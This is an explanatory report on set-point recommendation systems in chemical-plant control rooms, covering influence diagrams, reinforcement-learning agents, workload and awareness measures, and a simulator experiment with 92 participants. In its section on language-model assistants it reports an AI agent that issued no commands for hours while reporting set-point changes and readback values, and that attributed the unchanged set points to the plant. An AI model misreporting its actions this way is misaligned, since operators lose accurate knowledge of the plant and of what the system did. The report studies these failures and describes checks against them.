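# Operator performance when a system recommends set points in process-plant control rooms

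## What does an operator do when a system recommends a set point?

A few people in a control room supervise a process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, around the clock. Software makes most of the adjustments. For each important flow, pressure or temperature, a controller compares the measured value with a target, called the set point, and moves a valve or changes the power of a pump until the two agree. The control system sets the valve or pump in automatic mode, and the operator sets it in manual mode.

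*Decision Making for Process Control Management in Control Rooms* (Amazu, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) describes how automation has changed the operator's work. Operators do less by hand and spend more time monitoring the process, answering alarms and dealing with deviations, and the strain on them is increasingly mental. Recommendation systems, which some papers call decision support systems, are one attempt to help. The software proposes an action or a value, such as a nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour, and leaves the operator to carry it out. The operator can enter that value, enter a different one, or investigate first.

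### From the alarm to the new value

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes an upset in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. A pump draws liquid methanol out of a storage tank, and nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure. In automatic mode, the nitrogen flow is about 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour. Then the automatic control fails and the nitrogen stops. The pump keeps drawing methanol, so the pressure in the tank drops, and if it drops far enough, the tank can implode.

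In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the operator sits in front of three screens. The middle screen shows an overview of the whole plant. On the left screen, the operator can open a "mimic", a diagram of one plant section with its live readings. The right screen shows the alarm list and, depending on the version, written procedures and a box for recommendations.

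When a low-pressure alarm appears in the list, the operator acknowledges it, opens the mimic of the tank and finds hardly any nitrogen flowing, although the controller is still in automatic mode. That mismatch is the clue to the fault. The written procedure for this alarm has two steps each for troubleshooting, the control action and checking the result. The operator switches the nitrogen valve to manual, enters a flow and watches whether the pressure recovers. An operator with the recommendation system sees most of this worked out in a box that shows the name of the fault, the advice to leave automatic mode and the flow to enter, 5.6.

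In real upsets, alarms seldom come one at a time. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. Engineers give each alarm a priority so that the operator knows where to start. The guide suggests that about 80% of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The formaldehyde simulator marks these three levels in yellow, orange and red. The guide also assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes per alarm to assess the situation, correct it and see the measurement start to recover.

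At that pace one person can deal with 144 alarms in 24 hours. Thousands a day are common in the chemical industries, according to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and by the IChemE definition it lasts until the rate falls below five. Some of those alarms are nuisance alarms, which require no action or switch on and off rapidly. ISA, the automation engineers' society, warns that they do harm even when the plant is running well, because operators who hear many false alarms become less sensitive to real ones. The simulated plant has 80 alarms, including nuisance alarms that its designers added on purpose.

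Written procedures also have problems. In the simulator they are either a paper booklet, with a table of contents and yellow tags between plant sections, or a screen-based procedure, where the operator clicks on the plant section and then on the alarm. With both, the operator has to find the right page while the pressure is falling, and the instructions on it have to be correct. Amazu and colleagues cite two accidents in which procedures were inadequate. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, the procedure for filling the storage tank lacked detail, and overlapping mimics hid some critical alarms. Investigators of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery found outdated procedures, frequent false alarms and operators who had not followed the procedures correctly.

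### Four kinds of help

Software can step in at several points between the first drifting measurement and the new value. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be automatic to a greater or lesser degree. In the tank upset they look roughly like this:

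| Kind of help | In the tank upset | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Showing data | The mimic displays nitrogen flow and tank pressure | Find the fault, choose a value, enter it |
| Naming the fault | A message identifies a control valve failure | Choose a value, enter it |
| Recommending an action or value | The box proposes manual mode and 5.6 cubic metres an hour | Judge the advice, enter a value |
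| Applying the value (closed-loop control) | Software changes the nitrogen flow without waiting | Watch, and intervene if necessary |

When a system only recommends a set point, a wrong value has no effect on the plant until an operator enters it. This difference from closed-loop control matters a great deal for safety, and experiments can test whether operators catch wrong values or simply enter them. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes human work as well as replacing parts of it. Here, the operator has to judge a number instead of producing one, which may be easier or harder depending on what else the screen shows.

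In practice, a system can fit more than one category in the table. The system that Mietkiewicz and colleagues built also names the fault and warns of possible consequences up to ten minutes ahead. If operators do better with it, the diagnosis may have helped them more than the recommended set point did. Comparing operators with and without the whole system cannot separate the two effects.

### Measuring speed, accuracy and the state of the plant

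The formaldehyde experiment, a study of 92 people at the simulated plant, uses two measures of speed, both timed from the start of the fault. Reaction time ends when the operator switches from automatic to manual mode. Response time ends when the operator takes the corrective action, which in the tank upset is adjusting the nitrogen valve to the correct value. An operator who switches to manual immediately but doesn't know what value to enter will have a short reaction time and a long response time.

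Accuracy in the same experiment is the squared gap between the value entered and the middle of the range in the written procedure, so a lower score is better. If the procedure allowed 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, the middle would be 5.5. An entry of 5.6 would score 0.01, 4.5 would score 1, and 7.5 would score 4. Squaring makes large misses count much more than small ones. The score measures agreement with the procedure, which can differ from a good result in the plant. For example, 4.5 and 6.5 score the same, although the tank pressure would recover faster with the higher flow.

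To measure the result in the plant, researchers have to look at the process. Mietkiewicz and colleagues time how long the low-pressure alarm takes to clear. They label the fastest quarter of performances "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the rest "poor". Because these labels are relative, about half of any group would be labelled poor, even a group of experts. The labels are therefore useful for comparing groups, but not for deciding whether anyone was good enough. The criterion is firmer for a third upset in the same simulator, where the operator must keep a pressure switch from tripping for 18 minutes after the first alarm.

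### Measuring workload and situation awareness

An operator may get the right result while close to exhaustion, or without knowing why it worked. Studies therefore also measure workload, mostly with the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes it as the de facto method well beyond aviation. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. A typical question, from the Inclusive Interaction Lab's *Raw-NASA-TLX Questionnaire*, is "How mentally demanding was the task?"

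The original version has a second part. The manual from NASA pairs each of the six factors with every other, which makes 15 pairs, and the person picks the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is

workload = (sum of weight × rating) / 15.

An operator might rate mental demand 70 out of 100 (weight 5), time pressure 80 (weight 4), effort 60 (weight 3), performance 40 (weight 2), frustration 50 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). The weighted score is 980 / 15, or about 65. The plain average is about 52, because it counts physical demand, which hardly matters in a control room, as much as each of the other ratings.

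Many researchers skip the weights, so comparing scores across studies requires care. Even papers on the formaldehyde experiment differ. Mietkiewicz and colleagues use the plain average, while Amazu and colleagues print a formula with a square root over it. The root changes the size of individual scores but not their order. The performance scale also runs from good on the left to poor on the right, which, according to the NASA manual, has confused people.

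Situation awareness is harder to define. The most widely used definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator at the tank would notice that the nitrogen has stopped, understand that the pump is therefore lowering the pressure, and predict how a new flow will affect the pressure.

SART, the situation awareness rating technique, relies on self-rating after the task. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, in *Situation Awareness Measurement*, trace it to research on pilots. It has ten items on a seven-point scale, and one of them, in the Inclusive Interaction Lab's *Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, reads "How changeable is the situation?" The items fall into three groups: understanding (U), the demands of the situation (D) and the supply of attention (S). The score is

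SART = U − (D − S).

Two operators might both rate their understanding at 15 and their supply of attention at 18. The one who rates the demands at 15 gets a SART score of 18, while the one who found the upset simpler and rates the demands at 9 gets 24. A recommendation that makes an upset feel easy could therefore raise SART scores without any gain in knowledge. SART also relies on self-report, and people cannot report what they failed to notice.

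The situation present assessment method (SPAM) avoids self-rating by asking people questions while they work. Its developers asked air traffic controllers questions by telephone, such as which of two aircraft was higher. They used the time a controller took to answer correctly to indicate awareness, and the time taken to pick up the telephone to indicate workload. Researchers in the formaldehyde experiment used a looser version. They usually asked questions in about the 6th, 8th and 12th minute, such as "Why do you think the PAL01 alarm is activated?" (PAL01 is the low-pressure alarm), and scored each spoken answer from 1 to 5.

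Amazu and colleagues list different wordings of the first two questions for people with the recommendation system, such as what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear. This is a weakness because explaining a suggestion is a different test from explaining an alarm, so the questions could account for part of a gap in scores between the groups.

More generally, a SPAM question about an alarm draws attention to that alarm, as Salmon and colleagues point out. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) pooled 243 studies and found that SPAM interfered with the work in 40% of those examined for interference. Its sensitivity was 64%, against 94% for SAGAT, a method that freezes the simulation and typically blanks the screens before asking the questions. Endsley invented SAGAT and so is not a neutral judge, but the review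 also found that the two methods predicted performance equally well.

A measure of situation awareness cannot substitute for a measure of performance, or vice versa. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive link between the two. When a system recommends a set point, an operator with little awareness of the plant's state might still perform well by copying a correct recommendation.

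### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Copying the recommended set point may be sensible if the advice is nearly always right and checking it would take more time than the operator has. Over-reliance means following advice more often, or checking it less often, than its reliability warrants.

Operators can rely too much on the system in two ways. In the first, the operator follows wrong advice. For example, the system recommends too low a flow, the operator enters it, and the pressure keeps falling. In the second, the system doesn't flag a problem, and the operator misses it even though the ordinary displays would have revealed it. Researchers can easily overlook the second kind of error because there is no wrong entry to count.

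Under-reliance is the opposite error. An operator who disregards good advice, or works through the whole paper procedure every time before accepting it, loses time and sometimes enters a worse value than the system recommended.

In the formaldehyde experiment, the researchers compared the group with recommendations against other people who had the same coloured alarms and screen-based procedures but no recommendations. A separate group was needed because people get better at a simulator with practice, and everyone met the three upsets in the same order. If the same people had worked first without recommendations and then with them, practice alone could have made them faster. A comparison with people who had paper procedures and plain white alarms would have mixed the effect of the recommendations with that of better displays.

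To detect over-reliance, researchers need to include advice that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the box recommends 5.6 and two operators enter it, one after checking the nitrogen flow and the pressure, the other after reading only the box. Their entries are identical as long as the advice is right. If the box wrongly recommends 2.6, the first operator may stop while the second carries on. To detect the other form of over-reliance, researchers have to stage a fault that the system does not report.

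The comparison group also matters, because operators sometimes enter wrong values without advice. If 30 in 100 operators enter a wrong value after wrong advice and 25 in 100 do so with no advice, the advice accounts for only about five of the 30.

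## How does the system choose the value it recommends?

The recommendation system in the formaldehyde experiment uses an influence diagram, a network of probabilities with decisions and costs attached, to identify the likely fault and give a range for the new set point. A reinforcement learning agent, which learned by trial and error on the simulator, then proposes a single value. The operator sees that value only if it falls within the range.

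### Finding the fault

The influence diagram is built around a Bayesian network. Its nodes are quantities and conditions in the plant, such as the nitrogen flow, the tank pressure or a failed control valve, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of probabilities. The table for nitrogen flow, for example, includes the probability of each possible flow when the controller is in automatic mode and everything works. Mietkiewicz and colleagues derived many of these tables from the physical equations of the plant. No equation gives the probability that a valve will fail, so for such nodes they used logic and prior estimates, which they say still need revision.

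To detect a fault, the system checks whether the current readings fit together. It compares the probabilities of the separate readings with the probability of getting them all at once:

conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …)]

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the readings. Readings that normally occur together give a negative value. A positive value means the combination is rarer than it would be if the readings were independent, and the system treats it as a sign of a fault.

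In the tank upset, the controller is in automatic mode but hardly any nitrogen is flowing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller is in automatic mode 90% of the time, the flow is this low 2% of the time, and both are true 0.1% of the time. The product of the separate probabilities is 0.018, which is 18 times the joint probability of 0.001. The natural logarithm of 18 is about 2.9, so there is a conflict.

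The system then adds possible faults to the readings to find one that removes the conflict. If a control valve failure has a probability of 0.1%, and the failure and both readings occur together 0.08% of the time, the conflict value drops to about −3.8. The failure was unlikely beforehand, but it accounts for the readings, so the system reports it. This method can only find faults the designers put in the network, and it has difficulty distinguishing two faults that produce the same readings.

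### Forecasting the pressure

For the tank, the forecast relies on the gas law:

P = m × 8.314 × 1000 × 298 / (28 × V)

P is the pressure in pascals, m is the mass of nitrogen above the liquid in kilograms, V is the volume of the gas space in cubic metres, 298 is the temperature in kelvin (25 °C), and 28 is the molar mass of nitrogen. The paper misprints the temperature as 298 degrees Celsius and gives 28 as the molar mass of methanol, which is 32.

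In a gas space of 100 cubic metres, for example, losing one kilogram of nitrogen lowers the pressure by about 885 pascals. In the model, 101,200 to 102,600 pascals is safe, and the tank is certain to be destroyed below 96,800. The paper calls this an "explosion", but such a low pressure would crush the tank. Losing about five kilograms of nitrogen is therefore enough to lower the pressure from the bottom of the safe band to the point of certain destruction. In a gas space a tenth of the size, losing half a kilogram would be enough.

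The pressure can also fall without any nitrogen escaping, because the same gas fills a larger space as the methanol level drops. If the pump draws one cubic metre of methanol out of the example tank, the pressure falls from 101,900 to about 100,900 pascals. Adding about one cubic metre of nitrogen would prevent this. The usual flow keeps the pressure steady in normal operation, but once the pressure has dropped, the operator needs a higher flow for a while to restore it.

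The diagram repeats this calculation in ten one-minute steps. It starts from the current pressure, computes the nitrogen mass and gas volume a minute later, and uses the resulting pressure to start the next step. An error in an early step therefore carries over into later ones.

### Why the diagram gives only a range

For each possible action a, the diagram computes an expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₕ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

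The sum runs over the possible outcomes h, such as an implosion or no implosion. P(h | evidence) is the probability of an outcome given the readings, and U(a, h) is its value if the operator takes action a. The system recommends the action with the highest total. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support*, write the sum out for a nitrogen flow of 4 to 5 cubic metres an hour and a low-pressure alarm that is either on or off:

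EU(4–5) = U(4–5, on) × P(on | evidence) + U(4–5, off) × P(off | evidence)

The evidence has to include the action under consideration, because more nitrogen makes low pressure less likely. The notation does not show this, but in the actual model each decision changes the probabilities of the outcomes.

The utilities are monetary costs. The designers set the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. Suppose that an implosion costs the same, and that the probability of losing the tank either way is 10% with a flow of 1.5 to 4 and 1% with a flow of 4 to 7. The expected utilities are −$100,000 and −$10,000, so the system recommends the higher flow. The recommendation depends on these costs as well as the physics. If the designers had set the cost of an explosion at ten times that of an implosion, the system could recommend a lower flow for the same readings.

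The result is a range because the designers divided each quantity in the diagram into a limited number of intervals. They did this because a probability table can't have a row for every possible pressure. To fill in the pressure table, they took 25 values from each interval of nitrogen mass and gas volume, applied the gas law and counted how often the result fell in each pressure interval. This loses some precision. For example, 114 to 116 kilograms of nitrogen in 100 to 101 cubic metres could give a pressure anywhere from about 99,900 to 102,600 pascals, which is partly inside the safe band and partly below it.

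Narrower intervals would make the model more precise but also much larger. If mass, volume and pressure have 20 intervals each, the table has 8,000 entries, compared with 64,000 if they have 40 each. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that the model takes too long to compute with very fine intervals, and the ten time steps add to the computation.

In the tank upset, the best option is to leave automatic mode and set the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The operator still has to choose a flow within that range. A flow of 4.1 would do little more than stop the pressure from falling, while 6.9 would raise it quickly.

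### Narrowing the range to one number

The reinforcement learning agent fills this gap. During training it tries a value, observes how the simulated plant responds and receives a reward:

reward = −Σᵢ |yᵢ − yᵢ,target|

The yᵢ are process measurements, such as the tank pressure. The further they are from their targets, the lower the reward, and the best possible reward is zero. From many attempts the agent learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in state s:

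Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, and γ gives later rewards less weight. Because Q includes later rewards, a flow that brings the pressure back and keeps it there can score better than one that raises it quickly and then overshoots. The agent's output is continuous, so it can propose 5.6 instead of "4 to 7".

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each agent specialises in one kind of fault and the diagnosis from the influence diagram determines which agent runs. Specialisation makes training easier because the agent doesn't have to learn the whole plant, but it also means a wrong diagnosis can activate the wrong agent.

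It is hard to trace why an agent arrived at 5.6, so Mietkiewicz and colleagues added a safety rule. The system shows the operator the number if it lies within the range from the diagram. Otherwise, the system discards the number and shows only the range. In the tank upset, the system shows 5.6 but would discard 2.6.

The rule protects against a badly wrong proposal from the agent when the diagram is right. It doesn't catch a poor value inside the range, such as 4.1 when the pressure is already very low, and it doesn't help when the range itself is wrong. If the diagram had mistakenly recommended 2 to 4, a proposal of 2.6 would pass. Abbas and colleagues call the range a "confidence interval", which could mislead a reader who knows the term from statistics. The range is the interval with the highest expected utility, and it has no stated probability of containing the best value.

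Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, a preprint of the same work, treat the recommended values as "ideally optimal" for the purposes of the experiment. In simulated runs, the agents brought the plant back towards normal. But the agents had learned in the same kind of simulation, so these runs are weak evidence about a real plant with worn valves and drifting sensors. Abbas and colleagues also point out that participants who strayed further from the recommended values had worse outcomes. That would be expected even if the values were only decent, since a confused operator is likely both to enter odd values and to lose control of the plant.

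The written procedure gives a fixed range, but the recommended value depends on the current state of the plant. An operator who follows a recommendation away from the middle of the written range will get a worse score on the experiment's accuracy measure, even if the recommended value is better for the plant.

The operator sees none of these calculations on the screen. The procedure in the suggestion box is also shorter than the written one because it omits the troubleshooting steps, as the system has already carried out the diagnosis. The operator accepts the advice by clicking an acknowledgement button, which turns from purple to white (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*).

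### When the first advice is wrong

In the second upset, the primary nitrogen supply fails. The first readings look exactly like those in the tank upset, so the system wrongly reports a control valve failure. It re-evaluates after ten seconds, when the flow still doesn't match the set point. A fault in the automatic control alone cannot explain this, so the system changes its diagnosis to a failure of the primary supply and recommends switching to the backup.

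The backup takes two minutes to start, and during that time the nitrogen flow is at most 1.5 cubic metres an hour while the pump continues to empty the tank. The system recommends reducing the pump power, using a value from a second agent, so that the pressure falls more slowly. When the pressure is back in the target range, it recommends returning the pump to automatic mode. The ten-minute forecast is useful here because it extends well past the two-minute delay.

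The acknowledgement button blinks whenever the advice changes, because an operator who reads the first message and then turns to another screen could miss the correction.

In the third upset, a temperature controller between the heat recovery section and the absorber fails. The system first recommends switching to manual and changing the flow of cooling water to the absorber. Amazu and colleagues explain that this doesn't work because the researchers had also disabled the slider for manual control. The system then recommends calling the supervisor, who sends a field operator to repair the fault. Until the repair is finished, the control room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating by adjusting the temperature of its cooling water.

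A third agent supplies the values for that temperature. Abbas and colleagues plot a simulated run in which these values rise and fall like a wave, and they conclude that the reactor needs constant, abrupt adjustments. Software could make these adjustments easily in closed-loop control. But a good control strategy may still be poor advice for an operator who is also dealing with an alarm flood, because the adjustments are a lot of work for a person.

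The designers built the system for these same three upsets. For the third, they judged a model of the whole process infeasible and made a smaller one for that upset alone. The experiment therefore tests the advice under favourable conditions. Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that modelling an entire plant would take a lot of work, and that a simpler model might give only generic recommendations.

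Abbas and colleagues have since proposed an addition that monitors the operator as well as the plant. It uses a hidden Markov model, which estimates a state that can't be observed directly by analysing a sequence of events. The model uses process data, alarms and the operator's clicks to predict whether the operator will fail, and its predictions were correct 95.8% of the time on data from the experiment. If it predicts failure, the system could request permission to take over, and would then no longer be a pure recommendation system.

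### Rules and predictive control

The simplest alternative is a set of rules written by experts, such as "if these alarms are on and this flow is low, follow that procedure." Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe two such systems for nuclear power plants. One, by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), compares the current symptoms with a database and helps the operator find the right procedure for an abnormal situation. The other, by Kang and Lee (2022), monitors the plant in the first phase of an emergency and shows the most urgent tasks. It cut the number of tasks by 95% in tests with simulated emergencies.

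An operator can usually understand a rule, and an engineer can check it line by line. But rules handle uncertainty poorly. When a sensor is faulty or two faults look alike, a rule still either fires or doesn't, whereas a Bayesian network can give each explanation a probability. Rules also go out of date when the plant changes, and the operator may then see a clear instruction for the wrong fault, or no instruction.

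Model predictive control is closer to the influence diagram. It uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast the effects of possible adjustments over a period ahead, picks the best sequence, carries out the first step and repeats the calculation. Plants normally use it in closed-loop control. If it were used to give advice, the software would display the first step, for instance "nitrogen flow 5.6", for the operator to enter.

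Such a controller works with continuous values, so it needs no second program to turn a range into a number. But its recommendations depend on its model of the plant. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, note that conventional controllers of this kind need continuous maintenance and tuning, and can perform worse over time as the plant drifts. If the model assumes a working nitrogen valve and the valve is stuck, the recommended flow may look reasonable but have no effect, and the operator would have to notice that from the measurements.

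The same paper explains why its authors did not simply let a learning agent run the plant. An agent that pursues its goal without regard for stability could cause a catastrophe, it may lack information about the true state of the plant, and its behaviour in unusual situations is hard to predict. Their solution adds the agent's correction to the output of a conventional controller:

combined action = controller's action + agent's correction

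They tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements. The conventional controller protects the process in situations the agent has not learned to handle. The influence diagram plays a similar role in the formaldehyde system. Research on learning agents has spread well beyond this kind of control. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) covers batch processes, plant optimisation and supply chains.

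### Language-model assistants

Since 2025, developers have also built advisers from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test installation for reactor research. Software turns the sensor readings into sentences. The assistant then gives the operator advice in plain language, for example to move the control rods in steps of 5%, wait 30 seconds after each one and hold at 80%. It cited readings correctly, including a rod position of 65.91%, and flagged impossible data such as negative flows.

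Honeywell (2026) launched a commercial assistant for control rooms in March 2026, after pilots with the energy companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. It combines live and historical plant data with language models to advise operators, according to ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant* (2026). *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (Payne, 2026) reports Honeywell's figure that the assistant predicted alarm incidents five to ten minutes ahead on average. That is about the same time horizon as the influence diagram's, but lead time alone does not show how many of the predictions were false alarms.

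Language models can make mistakes that an influence diagram cannot. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of language-model agents in industrial settings, lists examples of such mistakes for a program that grades the agents' work. An agent might give a result for a sensor that doesn't exist, read 32 °C and report 52 °C, or announce success before it has finished. The examples don't show how often these errors occur.

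*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports how often an agent made unsupported factual claims while changing set points itself through a safety layer. With the model GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence available to the agent at that moment. Many were statements about the plant in turns when the agent had not read the plant data. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the data in every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. These runs differed in both the model and how consistently it checked the data, so either could explain the gap.

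The agent could control the equipment sensibly. In one run it raised a humidity set point from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the dew point approached its upper limit. But in another run it issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five set point changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the equipment. Twice it detected that the set point had not changed and attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on those reports would have been wrong about both the system's actions and the state of the plant.

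Developers are responding with checks much like the interval rule. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) let the language model propose ways to recover from a fault, but an external program tests every proposal against logical rules or in a simulation before it is carried out in the plant. *OperAItor* (2026) is an open-source framework for similar agents. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) limits the model to a fixed set of actions and screens each one in advance. It also raises the question of whether the model's reasoning improves control or the limits and screening account for the stable results. Similarly, in the formaldehyde system, the diagram alone might have helped operators nearly as much as the diagram and the agents together.

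Checks on the proposed action can't guarantee that the diagnosis is right. Neve's *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control* briefly describes a case where an AI system suggested replacing a thermocouple, a temperature sensor, when the actual fault was a sticky fuel valve. The plant restarted with the fault still there, and the furnace caught fire. Replacing a thermocouple is harmless in itself, so a program that only screened for dangerous actions would probably have allowed it.

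## Do people correct an upset faster and more accurately with recommendations?

In the formaldehyde experiment, people with recommendations switched to manual mode about three minutes sooner in both upsets at the methanol tank, but the values they entered were clearly more accurate in only one of them. In the third upset, at the reactor, no measure of speed, accuracy or plant outcome clearly improved. The system also warned people before the first alarm sounded, so the early warning may explain most of the time saved, rather than the recommended values.

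### Four groups and three upsets

The 92 volunteers in *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) were 56 men and 36 women with a mean age of 25, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. The researchers trained them on the day of the test. Instructors then rated from 1 to 5 how well each person could change a value, find a plant section, acknowledge an alarm and locate a procedure. Each volunteer worked through three upsets of 15 to 18 minutes, with about ten minutes between upsets for questionnaires and a break.

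There were four groups of 23, and each had one more kind of support than the group before:

| Group | Alarm priorities | Procedures | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Most of what follows compares group 4 (the advised group) with group 3 (the comparison group), because the two differ only in whether they had the recommendation system.

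Each upset was harder than the one before, and the fault always began 60 seconds into the session. In the tank upset, participants had to keep a low-pressure switch from tripping for seven minutes after the first alarm. When the nitrogen supply failed, they had to prevent an implosion. In the reactor upset, the only one with an alarm flood, they had to keep the reactor from overheating.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report splitting the participants equally among the groups but do not mention random assignment. With groups of 23, a few unusually capable people can shift an average. Abbas and colleagues found that both groups rated their familiarity with the process industry at 3 on average, and with control rooms at 2, on a scale of 1 to 5. A large imbalance in experience is therefore unlikely, although the groups could still have differed in skill.

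The number of people analysed also differs between the papers. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 23 people without recommendations and 25 with them, and used 21 from each group to compare performance. Abbas and colleagues give the same 23 and 25 but a total of 47 rather than 48. Amazu and colleagues start from 23 in every group and analyse 87 people in all, with 21 each in groups 3 and 4. If the simulator logged whole seconds, the decimals in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' average times for the first two upsets are consistent with 23 people per group but not with 21. Adding or removing one or two people would not change the large differences, but it could change whether a borderline result is statistically significant.

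### How much time people saved

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report the mean times below in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets. The standard deviation measures how widely individual times spread around the mean. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the recommendations had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

| Upset | Measure | Without recommendations | With recommendations | p |
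|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Reaction time | 276 (46) | 107 (131) | below 0.005 |
| Tank | Response time | 339 (150) | 259 (170) | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | Reaction time | 267 (80) | 63 (84) | below 0.005 |
| Nitrogen supply | Response time | 361 (103) | 155 (169) | below 0.005 |
| Reactor | Reaction time | 190 (117) | 117 (56) | 0.14 |
| Reactor | "Response time" | 788 (208) | 680 (226) | 0.08 |

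The last row needs separate treatment, because a longer time there is probably better.

The advised group reacted 169 seconds sooner on average in the tank upset and 203 seconds sooner when the nitrogen supply failed. These are large gains when a tank is losing pressure the whole time. But the advised group's standard deviation is larger than its mean. Since nobody can react in less than zero seconds, most people must have been very fast and a few very slow. For example, if 18 people had reacted in 40 seconds and five in 350, the mean would be 107 and the standard deviation 131, as in the table. The real times certainly varied more, but some people with recommendations probably reacted no sooner than the average person without them.

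The effect on response time in the tank upset is less certain. The advised group was 80 seconds faster, but individual times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from 175 seconds faster to 15 seconds slower.

Amazu and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2025 analysis. With recommendations, reaction times were significantly shorter in the first two upsets, but response times were significantly shorter only when the nitrogen supply failed. Recovery time, measured from the start of the fault until the low-pressure alarm clears, was significantly shorter with recommendations in both upsets at the tank. This is the more useful result for a plant, because an operator can switch to manual quickly and still leave the pressure too low.

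Both papers compare times by rank. The test ranks everyone from fastest to slowest and checks whether one group tends to come earlier. It suits skewed data like these because one person who takes ten minutes can't distort the result much. However, it gives little indication of how many seconds a typical operator would save.

### Earlier warning or better advice?

All these times are measured from the fault, which nobody can see when it happens. People without recommendations can notice the missing nitrogen on the mimic, but many will wait for the low-pressure alarm. The suggestion box shows the cause of the failure before the alarm, as Abbas and colleagues explain, so the advised group had a head start.

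Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alarm sounds 220 seconds after the fault and the system warns operators after 30 seconds. If all operators switch to manual 50 seconds after their first signal, their reaction times, measured from the fault, are 270 seconds without the system and 80 seconds with it. The advised group looks more than three times as fast only because its first signal came earlier.

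The reported times suggest that something like this happened. When the nitrogen supply failed, the comparison group switched to manual after 267 seconds and took the corrective action after 361 seconds, about 95 seconds later. The advised group took about 91 seconds between the same two steps. It was 207 seconds faster overall, and it gained 203 of those seconds before the switch to manual.

Noticing the problem earlier or diagnosing it faster would explain this, but a better set point would not. Response time in this upset ends when the operator switches from the primary to the backup nitrogen supply, which involves no set point. The largest gain in response time is therefore evidence for a system that warns and diagnoses, but hardly for recommended values.

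In the tank upset, where people did have to enter a nitrogen flow, the difference was reversed. The advised group took 152 seconds from the switch to manual to the corrective action, and the comparison group took 63. The recommendations may have slowed people down, but the way response time is defined could also explain the difference. Amazu and colleagues stop the clock at the last adjustment of the nitrogen valve, so a person who enters 5.6 after two minutes and fine-tunes the flow at minute five gets a response time of five minutes. Someone who started early had more time for such corrections, so careful follow-up could make an early response look slow.

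The comparison group's reaction times in the tank upset varied little, with a mean of 276 seconds and a standard deviation of 46, which also fits the idea that people waited for an alarm. Practice barely helped this group. The next upset began with the same signs at the same tank, and they reacted only nine seconds sooner. The advised group's reaction time fell from 107 seconds to 63, perhaps because people had learned to watch the suggestion box.

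The researchers' questions about the situation may also have affected the times. The first question usually came in about the sixth minute, but Amazu and colleagues mention that they treated the advised group differently, asking its members questions right after specific actions. In the tank upset, the comparison group switched to manual about five and a half minutes into the session, on average, and made the last adjustment after more than six and a half. A question in the sixth minute would have interrupted many of them during this work. It could have delayed them or, since one question was about the low-pressure alarm, pointed them to the problem. The reaction times are less likely to be affected, because on average operators reacted before the first question.

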